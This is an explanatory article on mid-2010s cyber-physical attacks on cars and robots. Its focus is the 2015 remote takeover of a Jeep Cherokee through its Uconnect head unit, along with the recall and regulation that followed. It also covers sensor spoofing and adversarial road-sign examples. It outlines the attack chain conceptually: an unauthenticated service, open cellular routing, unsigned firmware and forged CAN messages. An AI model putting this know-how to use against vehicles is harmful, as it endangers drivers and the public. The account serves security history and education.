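# Cyber-physical attacks on vehicles and robots in the mid-2010s, and the idea of AI security

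## How a car or robot senses and acts, and where attackers get in

A cyber-physical attack is an attack on computers or sensors that changes what a machine does in the physical world. Between 2015 and 2018, security researchers carried out such attacks on cars, drones and robots. They took control of a Jeep over a mobile network, blinded a driver-assistance camera with a laser pointer, and made a lidar (a laser-based distance sensor) detect walls that were not there. They also interfered with drones and surgical robots, and altered road signs so that image-recognition software misread them.

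In the same years, AI researchers were trying to work out what it would take to make an AI system secure, and the altered stop sign became a standard illustration. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, still lists it among the well-known cases in its guide to attacks on machine learning. What people learned about the machines from these attacks differs from what they came to mean by "AI security", because the attackers of the Jeep did not have to fool any AI.

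### From light to brakes

*Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, a 2015 paper by Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, gives a simple model of such a machine with three phases: sense, understand and act. The paper's diagram of the model comes from *Scalable Electronics Driving Autonomous Vehicle Technologies*, an account by the chip maker Texas Instruments of the electronics a self-driving car would need.

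In the sense phase, cameras, lidar, radar, ultrasound and satellite positioning gather raw data. In the understand phase, software uses each sensor's data to identify objects and their size, position and speed, then merges the results into a 3D map of curbs, lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians, signs and traffic lights. In the act phase, a program that Texas Instruments calls the "action engine" chooses whether to do nothing, warn the driver, add to the driver's input or take control. A drone or a factory arm goes through much the same phases, but controls rotors or joints instead of brakes and steering.

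In a car that brakes by itself for stop signs, light reflected from a sign passes through the windshield and lens to the camera's image sensor. The camera continually adjusts its exposure to the brightness of the scene and outputs a grid of pixel values. Software then picks out the regions of the image likely to matter, measures features of each, and passes those measurements to a classifier. This example is only an illustration, and the 2014 Jeep features described below do not include automatic braking for stop signs.

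A classifier assigns a cropped image to one of a fixed list of categories. A detector also finds where the object is in the whole scene. In 2015 either might use an older statistical method or a deep neural network. Either way, engineers trained a model on labeled examples instead of writing rules for what a stop sign looks like, and that model is the part of the car best described as AI.

Lidar can help measure the distance. It sends out laser pulses and times their return, and since light travels at a known speed, the delay gives the distance to whatever reflected the pulse. Sweeping the beam across the road gives the outlines of the objects on it. Lidar is of little use for reading the sign, and Petit and colleagues note that recognizing signs and lanes still depends largely on the camera. The software combines the camera's label with the measured distance and perhaps a stored map, and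 the action engine uses the car's speed to determine that it is time to brake.

That decision still has to reach the brakes. A modern car divides its work among many electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that each run one function, such as the engine, the airbags or the brakes. *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, 2011) cites an estimate of up to 70 ECUs in a luxury car. The units exchange short messages over the CAN (controller area network) bus, shared wiring on which every unit receives every message. *Exploring Controller Area Networks* (Foster and Koscher, 2015) gives the example of the anti-lock braking unit reporting the car's speed, which the speedometer displays, the engine controller uses for cruise control, and the radio uses to adjust its volume. In the stop-sign car, the action engine sends its request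 over the CAN bus, and the brake unit reads it and raises the brake pressure.

A car's radio is part of the head unit, the dashboard computer for radio, navigation and phone connections. The head unit receives signals from outside the car and can also be connected to its internal wiring. Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, picked the Jeep partly because its head unit was connected to both of the car's CAN buses.

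### Three places of attack

In security research, an outside attacker is a person or group with no authority over a system who tries to manipulate it. A threat model is a description of what that attacker wants, knows and can reach. The attack surface is the set of all points at which the attacker can feed input to the system. In a car, these points are in the computers and networks that carry commands, the physical signals that sensors receive, and the learned model that interprets those signals. In each of these three places, the car relies on an assumption to work normally, and an attacker can break that assumption.

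A car's computers and networks rely on the assumption that any message on the bus comes from a part of the car with good reason to send it. Bosch began work on CAN in 1983 and designed it for speed and reliability, with no built-in way to prove who sent a message. As Foster and Koscher explain, any unit can therefore send any message, and the other units cannot verify the sender. Someone with access to the bus can request braking when there is no stop sign, real or fake, bypassing the sensing and understanding phases.

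What this attacker needs is a way in. When researchers first showed in 2010 that bus messages could stop a car's engine and interfere with its brakes, critics replied that anyone with that sort of access could just as well cut the brake lines. Checkoway and colleagues accepted the criticism as fair and went looking for routes that do not require touching the car. They sorted these into three groups:

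- indirect physical access, such as a compromised computer at a repair shop or a doctored song file that the driver plays
- short-range wireless access, such as Bluetooth, with a transmitter somewhere between 5 and 300 meters away
- long-range wireless access, above all the car's own cellular connection, which works over any distance that the phone network covers

They also assumed that the attacker owns a car of the same model as the victim's and has the skill to work out how its software behaves. This takes a lot of preparation, but the attacker can do it at leisure and far from the victim.

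An attacker can also target the signals that the sensors receive instead of the software. These sensors are used on the assumption that light reaching the camera comes from an ordinary scene and that a pulse reaching the lidar is an echo of one the lidar sent. Jamming drowns out a sensor's signal, while spoofing supplies a false signal that is processed as real. Both require a source of the right kind of signal and a clear line to the sensor, and spoofing a lidar also requires accurate timing. Neither requires a password or a software flaw. Petit and colleagues spent less than 60 US dollars on hardware and used no knowledge of the sensors' internal workings. They considered an attacker in a neighboring car, at the roadside, or working as a mechanic with a short time alone with the vehicle. They tested separate sensors indoors and inferred what a moving car would have done with the false data.

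The learned model rests on a different assumption: that it will give an image the same label a person would. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. One classic way to make one, which NIST credits to Szegedy and colleagues, is to treat it as an optimization problem. Given an image *x* and a model *f*, the attacker looks for the smallest change *δ* that produces a chosen label *t*:

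minimize ‖*δ*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*

An attack is targeted if *t* is a particular label, such as "speed limit" for a picture of a stop sign, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters and can calculate which changes to an image will change the model's output most. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge but may be able to send the model many images and observe its answers. The attacker may instead train a substitute model, alter an image to fool it, and expect the same image to fool the real target. Attacks transfer between models often enough that NIST treats transfer as a separate method.

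On the road, the calculation is only the first step, because the attacker normally can't edit pixels inside the camera. He has to change the sign itself, with stickers or a printed overlay, and the change has to work at different distances, at different angles and in different lighting. Detectors are even harder to fool, because they examine many candidate boxes of different sizes around an object, and the altered sign has to fool the detector in several of them at once. But the attacker needs no electronic contact with the car.

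These entry points differ in how much they involve AI. NIST reserves the term "adversarial machine learning" for attacks that exploit the statistical nature of trained models, and treats attacks on the surrounding computers as ordinary cybersecurity. By that definition, putting the sticker on the sign is an attack on AI, but taking over a head unit is not, even if the car relies heavily on AI. Blinding a camera fits neither category well. The attacker has not broken into a computer or exploited a quirk of the model, since a person looking at the same washed-out picture would miss the sign too. Petit and colleagues do not make this distinction, and discuss misplaced signs, laser light and images that fool neural networks together as ways of attacking a camera.

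### How much a car of 2015 did by itself

What we can learn about AI from an attack also depends on how much of the driving the car was doing. The usual measure is a scale issued in January 2014 by SAE International, an engineering association that writes vehicle standards. The summary below follows SAE International's *Automated Driving*.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when needed |
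|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | human | human | human |
| 1, driver assistance | human and system | human | human |
| 2, partial automation | system | human | human |
| 3, conditional automation | system | system | human |
| 4, high automation | system | system | system, in some driving conditions |
| 5, full automation | system | system | system, in all driving conditions |

The important step is from level 2 to level 3, where the machine takes over the job of watching the road from the human. Warnings and momentary interventions do not count as automation on this scale, because they do not change the driver's role. A car that brakes automatically to avoid a collision, but otherwise leaves the driving to a person, is still at level 0.

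Accounts from the time seem to disagree about how automated cars were. In 2014, Texas Instruments put most modern vehicles at level 1, and some high-end ones, with cruise control and lane keeping working together, at level 2. Machine Design's *SAE’s 6 Levels of Self-Driving Cars*, published three years after the SAE standard, put the "vast majority" of cars and trucks at level 0. Much of the difference probably comes from the scales they used. Texas Instruments used the American road safety regulator's five-level scale, on which electronic stability control was enough for level 1. SAE's scale doesn't count momentary interventions, so it would put the same car at level 0. On either scale, the typical car of 2015 had a human driver who was responsible for everything.

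Valasek and Miller describe four assistance features in their 2014 Jeep: cruise control that slows down behind other vehicles and can stop the car, automatic braking before a collision, a lane system that adjusts the steering wheel when the car drifts, and a parking assistant. Such systems warn the driver, or briefly brake or steer, while a human remains in charge. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014) places systems that rely on a human driver outside conditional, high and full automation. The SAE levels are still in use. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the general public, states that a person using driver support features is driving, even with both feet off the pedals.

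The Jeep was not a self-driving car, so its takeover is no evidence that anyone could deceive one. Its assistance features mattered because they widened what an intruder could do to the car. In earlier work on a Ford and a Toyota, Valasek and Miller had found that automatic parking and lane keeping only work if the steering unit accepts commands from the CAN bus. Once a manufacturer has added such a feature, an intruder on the bus can try to send the same commands without having to trick the automation itself.

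### The order of events

The research priorities that AI researchers circulated in January 2015 came out months before the Jeep attack, so the attack cannot have prompted them, although the car studies of 2010 and 2011 could have. The later journal version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), defines security as preventing intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties. It first appeared in print at the end of 2015, when the Jeep attack was already famous, so the attack could have influenced it.

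- **May 2010:** Koscher and colleagues present the University of Washington's *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), a joint study with the University of California San Diego.
- **2011:** Checkoway and colleagues show that attackers can reach a car's internal network from a distance.
- **January 2014:** SAE International issues its levels of driving automation.
- **January 11, 2015:** Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announces a letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial.
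- **January 23, 2015:** Dewey (2015), in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, sets out examples of such research.
- **Summer 2015:** Miller and Valasek make public their remote takeover of the Jeep.
- **2015:** Petit and colleagues publish their laboratory attacks on a camera and a lidar.
- **2015 to 2017:** Several groups attack drones, surgical robots and factory arms.
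- **December 31, 2015:** Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, print the open letter in the issue of AI Magazine that also carries the full priorities paper.
- **2016 onward:** Researchers take sensor attacks from the laboratory bench to complete vehicles.
- **2016 to 2018:** Researchers alter road signs to fool image classifiers, and then detectors.

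## The remote takeover of a Jeep Cherokee in 2015

In the summer of 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee from miles away. They did so largely to settle an argument with carmakers, who still responded to research on forged CAN messages by objecting, as in 2010, that such attacks needed physical access to the car. Fortune (2015) described Miller as a security engineer at Twitter and Valasek as the director of vehicle safety research at IOActive, a cybersecurity firm.

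### The physical-access objection

That reply was out of date by 2011, when the team from Washington and San Diego repeated its 2010 attacks without touching the car. The team presented the results to a National Academy of Sciences committee on automotive safety that March, according to UW Security and Privacy's *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces at Usenix Security 2011* (2011). Neither of the team's papers named the car or documented the attacks in detail, so no particular manufacturer had to answer for them. Valasek and Miller believe the car was a 2009 Chevy Malibu.

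In their 2013 study *Adventures in Automotive Networks and Control Units*, Valasek and Miller assumed that an intruder could get in remotely and asked what the intruder could do next. They connected laptops to a 2010 Ford Escape and a 2010 Toyota Prius and found that in some circumstances they could control steering, braking, acceleration and the display. GBH (2015) reports that they jerked the Prius's steering wheel and disabled the Ford's brakes. Connecting the laptops was not hard because, as Foster and Koscher point out, the law requires carmakers to provide interfaces to the network. Unlike the academics, Valasek and Miller published their tools and the exact messages, and the American road safety regulator later used the tools in its own testing.

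Toyota replied that its focus was to "prevent hacking from a remote wireless device outside of the vehicle". The 2013 tests had indeed left out remote hacking, but Toyota's reply didn't address the 2011 result. Together, the two studies were already evidence that an outsider could get in and then move the controls, but nobody had publicly demonstrated both steps on one named, recent car and explained how.

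To find that car, Valasek and Miller spent part of 2014 comparing many models on paper, and published the comparison as *A Survey Of Remote Automotive Attack Surfaces*. They assessed how many ways an attacker could get into each model, how hard it would be to send messages from there to the safety-critical control units, and what those units could then be made to do. The 2014 Jeep Cherokee was one of three promising targets, and it fitted their budget. They cautioned that this did not make other manufacturers' cars secure. Because they picked the Jeep for looking easy to attack, the takeover is good evidence of what was possible in 2015 but weak evidence of how many other models had the same problem.

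### From the mobile network to the brakes

Harman Kardon built the Jeep's head unit, called Uconnect, which connected the car to Sprint's mobile network. Keeping an attacker on that network from reaching the brakes depended on four assumptions, each somewhat reasonable as long as the one before it held.

The first weakness was in a service that the head unit's programs used to pass requests to one another. Anyone who could open a network connection to the head unit could also reach this service, and it required no password. It would have had little need for one if only the car's own software could reach it. Valasek and Miller found a programming error that would let them run their own commands, but they didn't need it, because the service already offered a function for running any command. With this access they could read the car's location, set the fan speed and radio volume, put a picture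 on the screen, and stop the radio's knobs from working.

The researchers first got in over the car's Wi-Fi hotspot, but this attack had limited reach. Owners had to pay $34.99 a month for the hotspot, so most owners probably did not have it, and its range was about 32 meters. The researchers then found that the service they had exploited over Wi-Fi could also be reached over the cellular connection, which came with the car.

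The second assumption, which Miller and Valasek initially shared, was that Sprint blocked traffic between two customers' devices. To get around this, they bought used femtocells, small base stations that carriers give to customers with poor reception at home, and got the Jeep to connect through one of them. This worked, but again only at close range. Then they tried an ordinary Sprint phone and found that Sprint did not block the traffic. Any device on its network could contact any other, anywhere in the country, and Valasek reached the Jeep in St. Louis from Pittsburgh. The attacker had to be on Sprint's network and could not connect from just anywhere on the internet.

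At this point they controlled the head unit but not the car. The head unit's main processor had no direct connection to the CAN bus. A second chip did, and it would send only a fixed set of messages on the main processor's behalf. This barrier rested on the third assumption, that the second chip would always run its maker's software. But the main processor could replace that software, and the chip did not check where the new version came from. Valasek and Miller spent several weeks figuring out how the original software worked, the most laborious part of the project, and then wrote a version that passed on any message they chose. Installing it took about 25 seconds and restarted the head unit, which a driver might notice. A mistake would have permanently ruined the unit.

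The usual protection against this is code signing, in which a chip accepts new software only if it carries a digital signature that only the manufacturer can produce. Miller (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, considers its absence one of the main lessons of the attack. He doubts that he and Valasek would have continued if the chip had required signed software, and they would then have shown only the takeover of the head unit. He adds that a group from the Keen Security Lab in China got past a similar chip in a Tesla Model S in the same way in 2016, and that Tesla then introduced signing. His doubt concerns the effort required, and an attack might still have been possible. The 2015 paper also lists flaws in the Jeep's second chip that might have let an attacker in without replacing its software, which Miller and Valasek never tested because they didn't need to.

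The last assumption, built into the CAN bus itself, was that a well-formed message comes from a legitimate sender. Some of the Jeep's messages carried a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message that lets the receiver tell whether the data arrived intact. But anyone who knows how to calculate the checksum can still forge a message. To find the calculation, the researchers bought a spare parking-assist unit and studied its software. The same calculation worked for every message they cared about that had a checksum of the same length as the unit's.

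The research program ran for three years, and the mechanics' diagnostic equipment alone cost more than $6,700. Once the attack was developed, repeating it took very little effort, because the same steps worked on the next car.

### The road test

Andy Greenberg, a writer for Wired, drove the Jeep onto a highway near St. Louis while Miller and Valasek worked from miles away. He knew they would attack the car but not what they would do. The air vents came on at full blast, then loud music he could not turn down, then the wipers and wiper fluid, according to PBS News Hour, which interviewed him the day after Wired published the story on July 21. The researchers also put a picture of themselves on the display. Then the car stopped responding to the accelerator. IEEE Spectrum's *Hackers Commandeer a Moving Jeep* reports that he slowed to a crawl, on a stretch that he told PBS had no shoulder.

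News reports differ on that last step. In the PBS narration, the hackers kill the engine, while IEEE Spectrum and Greenberg himself report that they cut the transmission. The transmission is more likely, because the engine command that Valasek and Miller describe in their paper works only at low speed. The paper describes no command for the transmission, so this step is less well documented than the rest. Valasek and Miller write that "most" control units refuse a mechanic's commands at speed, and the transmission unit may have been an exception.

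The other dangerous effects took place away from the highway. Greenberg also lost his brakes, but while parking in front of a ditch.

| Effect in 2015 | Speed at which it worked |
|---|---|
| Radio, air vents, wipers, display | highway speed |
| Loss of drive | highway speed |
| Engine shut off | low speed only |
| Brakes disabled | low speed only |
| Steering wheel turned | low speed only; in reverse, according to PBS |

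Hackett (2015), in *Wired Jeep hack*, worried that the stunt would overshadow its message. Other drivers on that road had not agreed to take part, and Greenberg admitted that a closed course might have been better if they had known how it would go. Readers could also easily conclude from the stunt that the hackers could steer the car or cut its brakes at 70 mph, which they had not shown in 2015. IEEE Spectrum described the test as staged but genuine, which seems right. Miller owned the car, and he and Valasek had prepared for months, but they sent the commands over the public mobile network to a car with no modified hardware.

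### Why the steering worked only at low speed

Two features of the Jeep limited what the attackers could do. The first involved diagnostic messages, the commands a mechanic uses to test or service a part. One of them bleeds the brakes, a normal workshop procedure that disables braking while it runs. For safety, most control units ignored diagnostic messages once the car was going faster than about 5 to 10 mph.

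The remaining option was to forge the ordinary messages that control units exchange while the car is moving, including requests to brake or steer. An attacker can do this at any speed, but the real control unit keeps sending its own messages. In the Toyota Prius, the researchers had overcome this easily. The car's collision-prevention system constantly reported that there was no need to brake, so they flooded the bus with messages reporting the opposite, and the brake unit acted on whichever message it received more often. The Jeep's brake unit detected the contradiction and switched off collision prevention. The Jeep's parking system also shut down when it received conflicting messages, although the steering wheel might move a little first.

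The researchers got around this by silencing the parking unit. A control unit stops sending its normal messages in diagnostic mode, so they put the parking unit into that mode and then sent steering requests in its place. But entering diagnostic mode requires a diagnostic message, so the attack again worked only at low speed.

Valasek and Miller warned against reading too much into this protection. They made only a "minimal effort" on the Jeep's physical controls because their subject was remote entry and they did not want to repeat the year they had spent working out messages for the Ford and Toyota. They also pointed out that an attacker might get past the rule by forging the car's speed. The limits of the 2015 attack therefore partly reflect the car's design and partly how long two people had worked on it.

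Miller and Valasek (2016), in *Advanced CAN Injection Techniques for Vehicle Networks*, concede that safety-critical systems are often resilient to injected messages, but present ways to bypass many of the restrictions. Kerner (2016), in *Car Hackers Return to Black Hat to Reveal New Flaws*, describes the two main ideas. One was to start a software update on a control unit while the car was stationary, when the speed rule did not apply, and then drive off. The other was to get forged messages accepted in place of the legitimate ones, which kept the receiving unit from detecting a conflict and shutting down.

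According to Fierce Electronics' *Car Hackers Take Control of Jeep's Steering and Braking*, they used these to turn the steering wheel 90 degrees at 60 mph, and could also press the accelerator and disable the brakes at high speed. In one test the Jeep ended up in a ditch. The speed limit was therefore an obstacle that more work could remove.

By 2016, however, Chrysler and Sprint had closed the remote route, so Miller and Valasek sent these messages through a physical connection in the car. Chrysler replied that it admired their creativity but that they had found no new remote way into the vehicle. Toyota had made the same argument in 2013, and both companies were right about the test in question. Chrysler's argument was weaker, though, because the same two people had got into the same model remotely a year earlier. Miller's 2019 article moves from the remote takeover to steering and braking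 "at speed" within a few lines, although these were separate results. The pair showed remote entry in 2015 and high-speed steering in 2016, and the published tests do not combine the two in a single attack on an unmodified car.

### How many cars were exposed

Other Chrysler models had the same head unit, and Valasek and Miller wanted to know how many cars an attacker could reach. From a device on Sprint's network, they scanned for head units that responded the way theirs did. They found Dodge, Ram, Jeep and Chrysler models from 2013 to 2015. They did not break into any of these cars, so they could not be completely certain the attack would have worked.

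In one session they found 2,695 vehicles, with 21 duplicates, which they recognized by the cars' identification numbers. From these two numbers they estimated the total with mark and recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. A biologist catches some fish in a lake, marks them, puts them back, and later catches a second batch. If 1 percent of the second batch are marked, the first batch was probably about 1 percent of all the fish in the lake.

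With *n*₁ animals in the first catch, *n*₂ in the second and *m* animals in both, the version that Valasek and Miller used is

*N* ≈ (*n*₁ − 1)(*n*₂ − 1) / (*m* − 2)

They set both catches to 2,695 and *m* to 21, which gives 2,694 × 2,694 / 19, or about 381,980 vehicles. They put the uncertainty at plus or minus 89,393, so the range was roughly 292,000 to 471,000. That margin is one standard deviation, so the true figure could fall outside the range fairly often even if the method fitted perfectly. Doubling the margin raises the upper end only to about 561,000, and Chrysler's recall covered 1.4 million vehicles. The researchers later commented that their estimate "was a bit low".

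One problem with the calculation would have made the estimate too high. The method requires two separate samples, but the researchers had only one scan and entered it twice. A single scan of 2,695 sightings contains about half as many pairs that could match as there are between two scans of that size. If each sighting were an independent random draw, 21 matches in one scan would imply a population of about 173,000, less than half the published estimate. Using the same scan twice therefore can't explain why the estimate was lower than the number of vehicles recalled.

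A better explanation is that some cars were more likely to be found than others. The formula assumes that the scan was equally likely to find any car, but the head unit only responded while the car was on. A pickup truck in use all day might be found twice, while a car parked in a garage could not be found at all. Finding busy vehicles more than once lowers the formula's estimate of the population, and parked vehicles are left out of the count. The scan also covered only the ranges of network addresses where the researchers knew there were such cars, and they thought other ranges might contain more. They acknowledged that their setup did not quite match the formula's assumptions, and noted that Chrysler had sold about a million vehicles in 2014 alone.

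The recall figure counts vehicles that Chrysler considered potentially vulnerable, which could include some that were seldom or never on the network, so it doesn't measure how many cars were reachable either. Miller nevertheless wrote in 2019 that he could have compromised any of 1.4 million vehicles from his living room. The safer claim is "hundreds of thousands", the phrase used in the 2015 paper's conclusion.

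Attacking a random car was easier than finding a particular one. A car's network address changed each time it started, and Sprint's connections were slow, so Valasek and Miller thought that finding a specific car might take up to a few hundred devices scanning at once. An attacker could also have written a worm, a program that spreads by itself, because each captured head unit could look for others and attack them without any action by a driver.

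### Disclosure and repair

Valasek and Miller told Chrysler about the problems as they found them, over about nine months:

- **October 2014:** They report that the head unit's internal service is open to outsiders.
- **March 2015:** They report that they can reprogram the second chip to send any CAN message, and that they plan to present their findings at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences in August.
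- **May 2015:** They report that the service is reachable over the mobile network and not only over Wi-Fi.
- **July 2015:** They send advance copies of their paper to Chrysler, Harman Kardon, the American road safety regulator, and QNX, which makes the head unit's operating system.
- **July 16, 2015:** Chrysler releases a patch.
- **July 21, 2015:** Wired publishes its article.
- **July 24, 2015:** Sprint blocks the traffic that the attack used, and Chrysler voluntarily recalls 1.4 million vehicles.

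The full paper followed on August 5, according to IOActive's page for Valasek and Miller's work. The magazine article can explain at most part of the response to the attack. Chrysler released a patch before the article appeared, two months after learning that the attack worked over the mobile network, although by then it also knew that a public talk was coming. The recall and Sprint's block came only after nine months of private warnings, within three days of the article.

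Chrysler's patch made the head unit refuse incoming connections, which the researchers confirmed with a scan before and after, although they did not study the patch closely. The car could not download the patch, so owners had to install it from a USB drive or visit a dealer, and Greenberg told PBS that Chrysler had released it "very quietly". Sprint's block required nothing from owners and covered every car on its network at once, but it left unpatched cars open to an attacker close enough to use Wi-Fi or a femtocell. According to Kerner, Miller joked at Black Hat in 2016 that Chrysler and Sprint had done such a good job that they had hampered his further research.

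Both repairs kept outsiders off the bus but did not change what someone with access to it could do, so the 2016 tests could continue from where the 2015 tests had stopped.

### What was AI in this attack

The attack did not deceive any learned model. Miller and Valasek did not alter a sign, a lane marking or a sensor reading, and their steering commands would have worked the same whatever was in front of the Jeep's camera.

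Automation mattered because, as in the Ford and Toyota, it had given computers control of the steering. The researchers considered the parking system the easiest way to use that control in a modern car, and wrote that they had already steered an earlier car through it at high speed with CAN messages alone. They also believed that such features make driving safer. A carmaker that adds them gains that benefit but accepts a new risk, which depends on how well it secures the CAN bus.

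For this reason, Miller saw no need for a new science of vehicle security. In his 2019 article, he recommends treating the car as a small computer network and applying methods companies already use in their offices: fewer entry points, signed software, separation between networks, and detection of unusual activity. Although he had attacked the Jeep hundreds of times, it never reported a problem to Chrysler or took any significant defensive action. He suggests that a car that detects an attack could warn the driver and turn off the advanced features most vulnerable to manipulation.

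The Jeep's brake unit already did something like this when it received conflicting messages and shut down collision prevention. This kept the attackers from slamming on the brakes, but it also let them disable collision prevention just by sending messages that contradicted the real ones. That tradeoff is probably a good one when a human is driving, but it would be much harder to justify in a car with no driver to take over.

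## The recall and the vehicle security rules that followed

Chrysler's July 2015 recall was the first by a carmaker over hacking fears, according to Reuters' *FBI Warns of Vehicle Hacking Risks* (2016). Earlier disputes over American recall law had mostly concerned parts that fail, such as carburetors and windshield wipers. The Jeep's head unit had not failed in that sense, and no customer had complained about the flaw. Chrysler and the regulator therefore disagreed about whether the car had a defect.

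### Whether a security flaw is a defect

Chrysler, by then formally named FCA US, knew of the problem before Miller and Valasek contacted it. In a chronology for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, FCA US (2015) wrote that a third party testing the head units had found the open connection in January 2014, nine months before the researchers' first report. The supplier began work on a fix at once, and FCA US started building it into new 2015 models in July 2014. Owners of 2013 and 2014 models had to wait another year for the fix.

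FCA US first planned to offer the update as a product improvement, with letters to owners but no recall. It told NHTSA of this plan on July 15, 2015, and released the update the next day. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), the agency received the researchers' report on July 20. It asked for a recall on July 21, the day Wired published its article.

FCA US agreed to the recall on July 23, but its committee decided that the flaw was not a "defect" as the law defines it. The company knew of no break-in outside research, and Sprint had just closed the route for long-range attacks. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) described the remaining risk as limited to short-range attacks on the roughly 3 percent of owners who subscribed to the Wi-Fi hotspot. Three percent of the 1,416,903 recalled vehicles is about 42,500.

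In the same filing, FCA US wrote that exploiting the flaw had required "physical access to a subject vehicle". This is misleading, because the researchers needed access to a Jeep only to prepare the attack. The statement resembles the earlier objection that attacking a car requires physical access, which this attack had already disproved.

In March 2016, the FBI and NHTSA published a warning, *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, that explains why NHTSA considered the risk unreasonable. An intruder could control critical systems, a huge number of vehicles were exposed, and the researchers were about to publish most of their work. The recall was still necessary after Sprint's block, which did not stop short-range attacks.

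NHTSA's last reason is uncomfortable for researchers because it means their publication made the cars more dangerous, at least until owners had the update. But the flaw already existed, and at least one other tester had found it. Without a publication date, FCA US might well have taken longer to repair the older cars.

Nobody settled whether the vulnerability was legally a safety defect. FCA US's interim letter to owners, *Radio Security Vulnerability*, opens by stating that the company had decided a safety defect existed, though it told NHTSA the opposite. That sentence was probably standard wording for recall letters. When NHTSA closed its review of the recall in January 2016, it added that this was not a finding that no defect existed.

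The recall also became linked with a $105 million penalty that NHTSA imposed on the company the same week. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* mentions the two together, but the company was already in trouble over 23 other recalls covering more than 11 million vehicles.

### How many cars got the repair

Owners who neither downloaded the update nor visited a dealer could wait for FCA US to mail them a USB drive. In its joint warning with NHTSA, the FBI pointed out that criminals could also mail drives containing malicious software, and advised owners to check that any recall notice was real.

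The counts below come from FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). The percentages follow from its figures.

| Date of report | Vehicles "remedied" | Share of recalled vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| October 2016 | 1,359,882 | 96% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 99% |

The vehicles counted as "remedied" include those that needed no repair on inspection and those returned to inventory. FCA US did not explain how it counted owners who installed the update at home, or why the total rose by 225,000 in one quarter of 2016. The figures therefore support the claim that the company had dealt with nearly all the cars within two years, but not that 1.4 million cars had received new software.

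NHTSA also checked whether the recall covered enough vehicles. FCA US added 7,810 Jeep Renegades in August 2015. Other Chrysler models with Uconnect radios did not have the flaw because they had no built-in cellular or short-range wireless connection. Harman had supplied similar units to other carmakers, but Fortune (2016) reports that the regulator found the problem only in Chrysler vehicles. Audi and Bentley, for example, had added several layers of security and divided the communication systems into separate parts. This suggests that the risk depended heavily on how the carmaker connected the head unit to the rest of the car.

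### The Senate bill and the regulator's guidance

On July 21, 2015, the day of the Wired article and of NHTSA's request, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make car security compulsory. The U.S. Senate's *SPY Car Act of 2015* (2015) would have required carmakers to:

- protect every entry point to a car's electronics with "reasonable measures"
- isolate the software that affects the driver's control from other software
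- test these protections, for instance by hiring people to try to break in, and update them
- equip the car to detect, report and stop attacks immediately

Each violation would have cost up to $5,000, and a label on new cars would have shown buyers how far a model exceeded the minimum. The isolation rule targeted the weakness in the Jeep, although Chrysler could have argued that the second chip in the head unit was already a reasonable measure. The bill allowed three years for writing the rules and two more before they applied to new cars, so even if it had passed quickly in 2015, it would not have affected cars until about 2020.

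The bill defined hacking as unauthorized access to a car's electronic controls or driving data. On a plain reading, it would not have covered shining a laser at a camera or putting a sticker on a stop sign, because neither gives the attacker such access.

The SPY Car Act of 2015 never reached a vote. ProPublica's *S.1806* (2015) lists no action after the Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. A new version also never reached a vote, according to LegiScan's *SPY Car Act of 2017* (2017).

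Meanwhile, in a draft bulletin of April 2016 on how existing law applied, NHTSA (2016) argued that a software weakness is a defect once engineers know its cause, even if nothing has yet gone wrong. To decide whether the risk was unreasonable, the agency would consider how long the flaw had been known, what expertise and equipment an attack required, how much attackers could learn about the system, and how long they had to act.

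The Jeep's result on these factors is mixed. The attack took experts months of work, and Chrysler did not publish how its system worked. But someone had discovered the flaw 18 months before the recall, an attacker could try whenever the car was on, and an ordinary phone was enough to reach it. The draft's example was clearer. If a flaw in Wi-Fi or the entertainment system gave remote access to brakes or steering, NHTSA might treat it as a defect that required a recall. The Jeep's flaw fit this description, but Chrysler's committee had decided that it was not such a defect.

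After comments from the public and industry, the agency withdrew from this position, at least on paper. Its final bulletin of September 2016 covered only automated safety technologies and left cybersecurity to later guidance. In the bulletin, NHTSA (2016) maintained that cybersecurity was within its authority and kept the principle that a software defect can exist without any failure, but it dropped the five factors. A month later, the agency published *Cybersecurity Best Practices for Modern Vehicles* (2016), which was not binding on carmakers.

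The updated version, NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), is also voluntary. It mainly recommends protecting a car in layers, on the assumption that an attacker will get through some of them, and making sure the car still behaves safely when that happens. It also advises carmakers to keep a list of the software in every control unit so they can quickly tell which models a newly discovered flaw affects.

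Unlike the Senate bill, the 2022 guidance covers attacks that don't involve breaking into a car's computer systems. NHTSA asks manufacturers to consider false satellite positioning signals, altered road signs, jammed or spoofed lidar and radar, blinded cameras, and inputs that cause a machine learning system to detect things that are not there. The guidance cites the 2015 experiments of Petit and colleagues on camera blinding. It still calls the manipulation of sensor data an "emerging area" and doesn't specify how well a car must withstand any of these attacks.

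### The owners' lawsuit

Four car owners also sued FCA and Harman, in *Flynn v. FCA US*, on behalf of everyone who had bought or leased an affected vehicle. They argued that they had overpaid because they hadn't known about the flaw, but they did not claim that anyone had hacked their cars.

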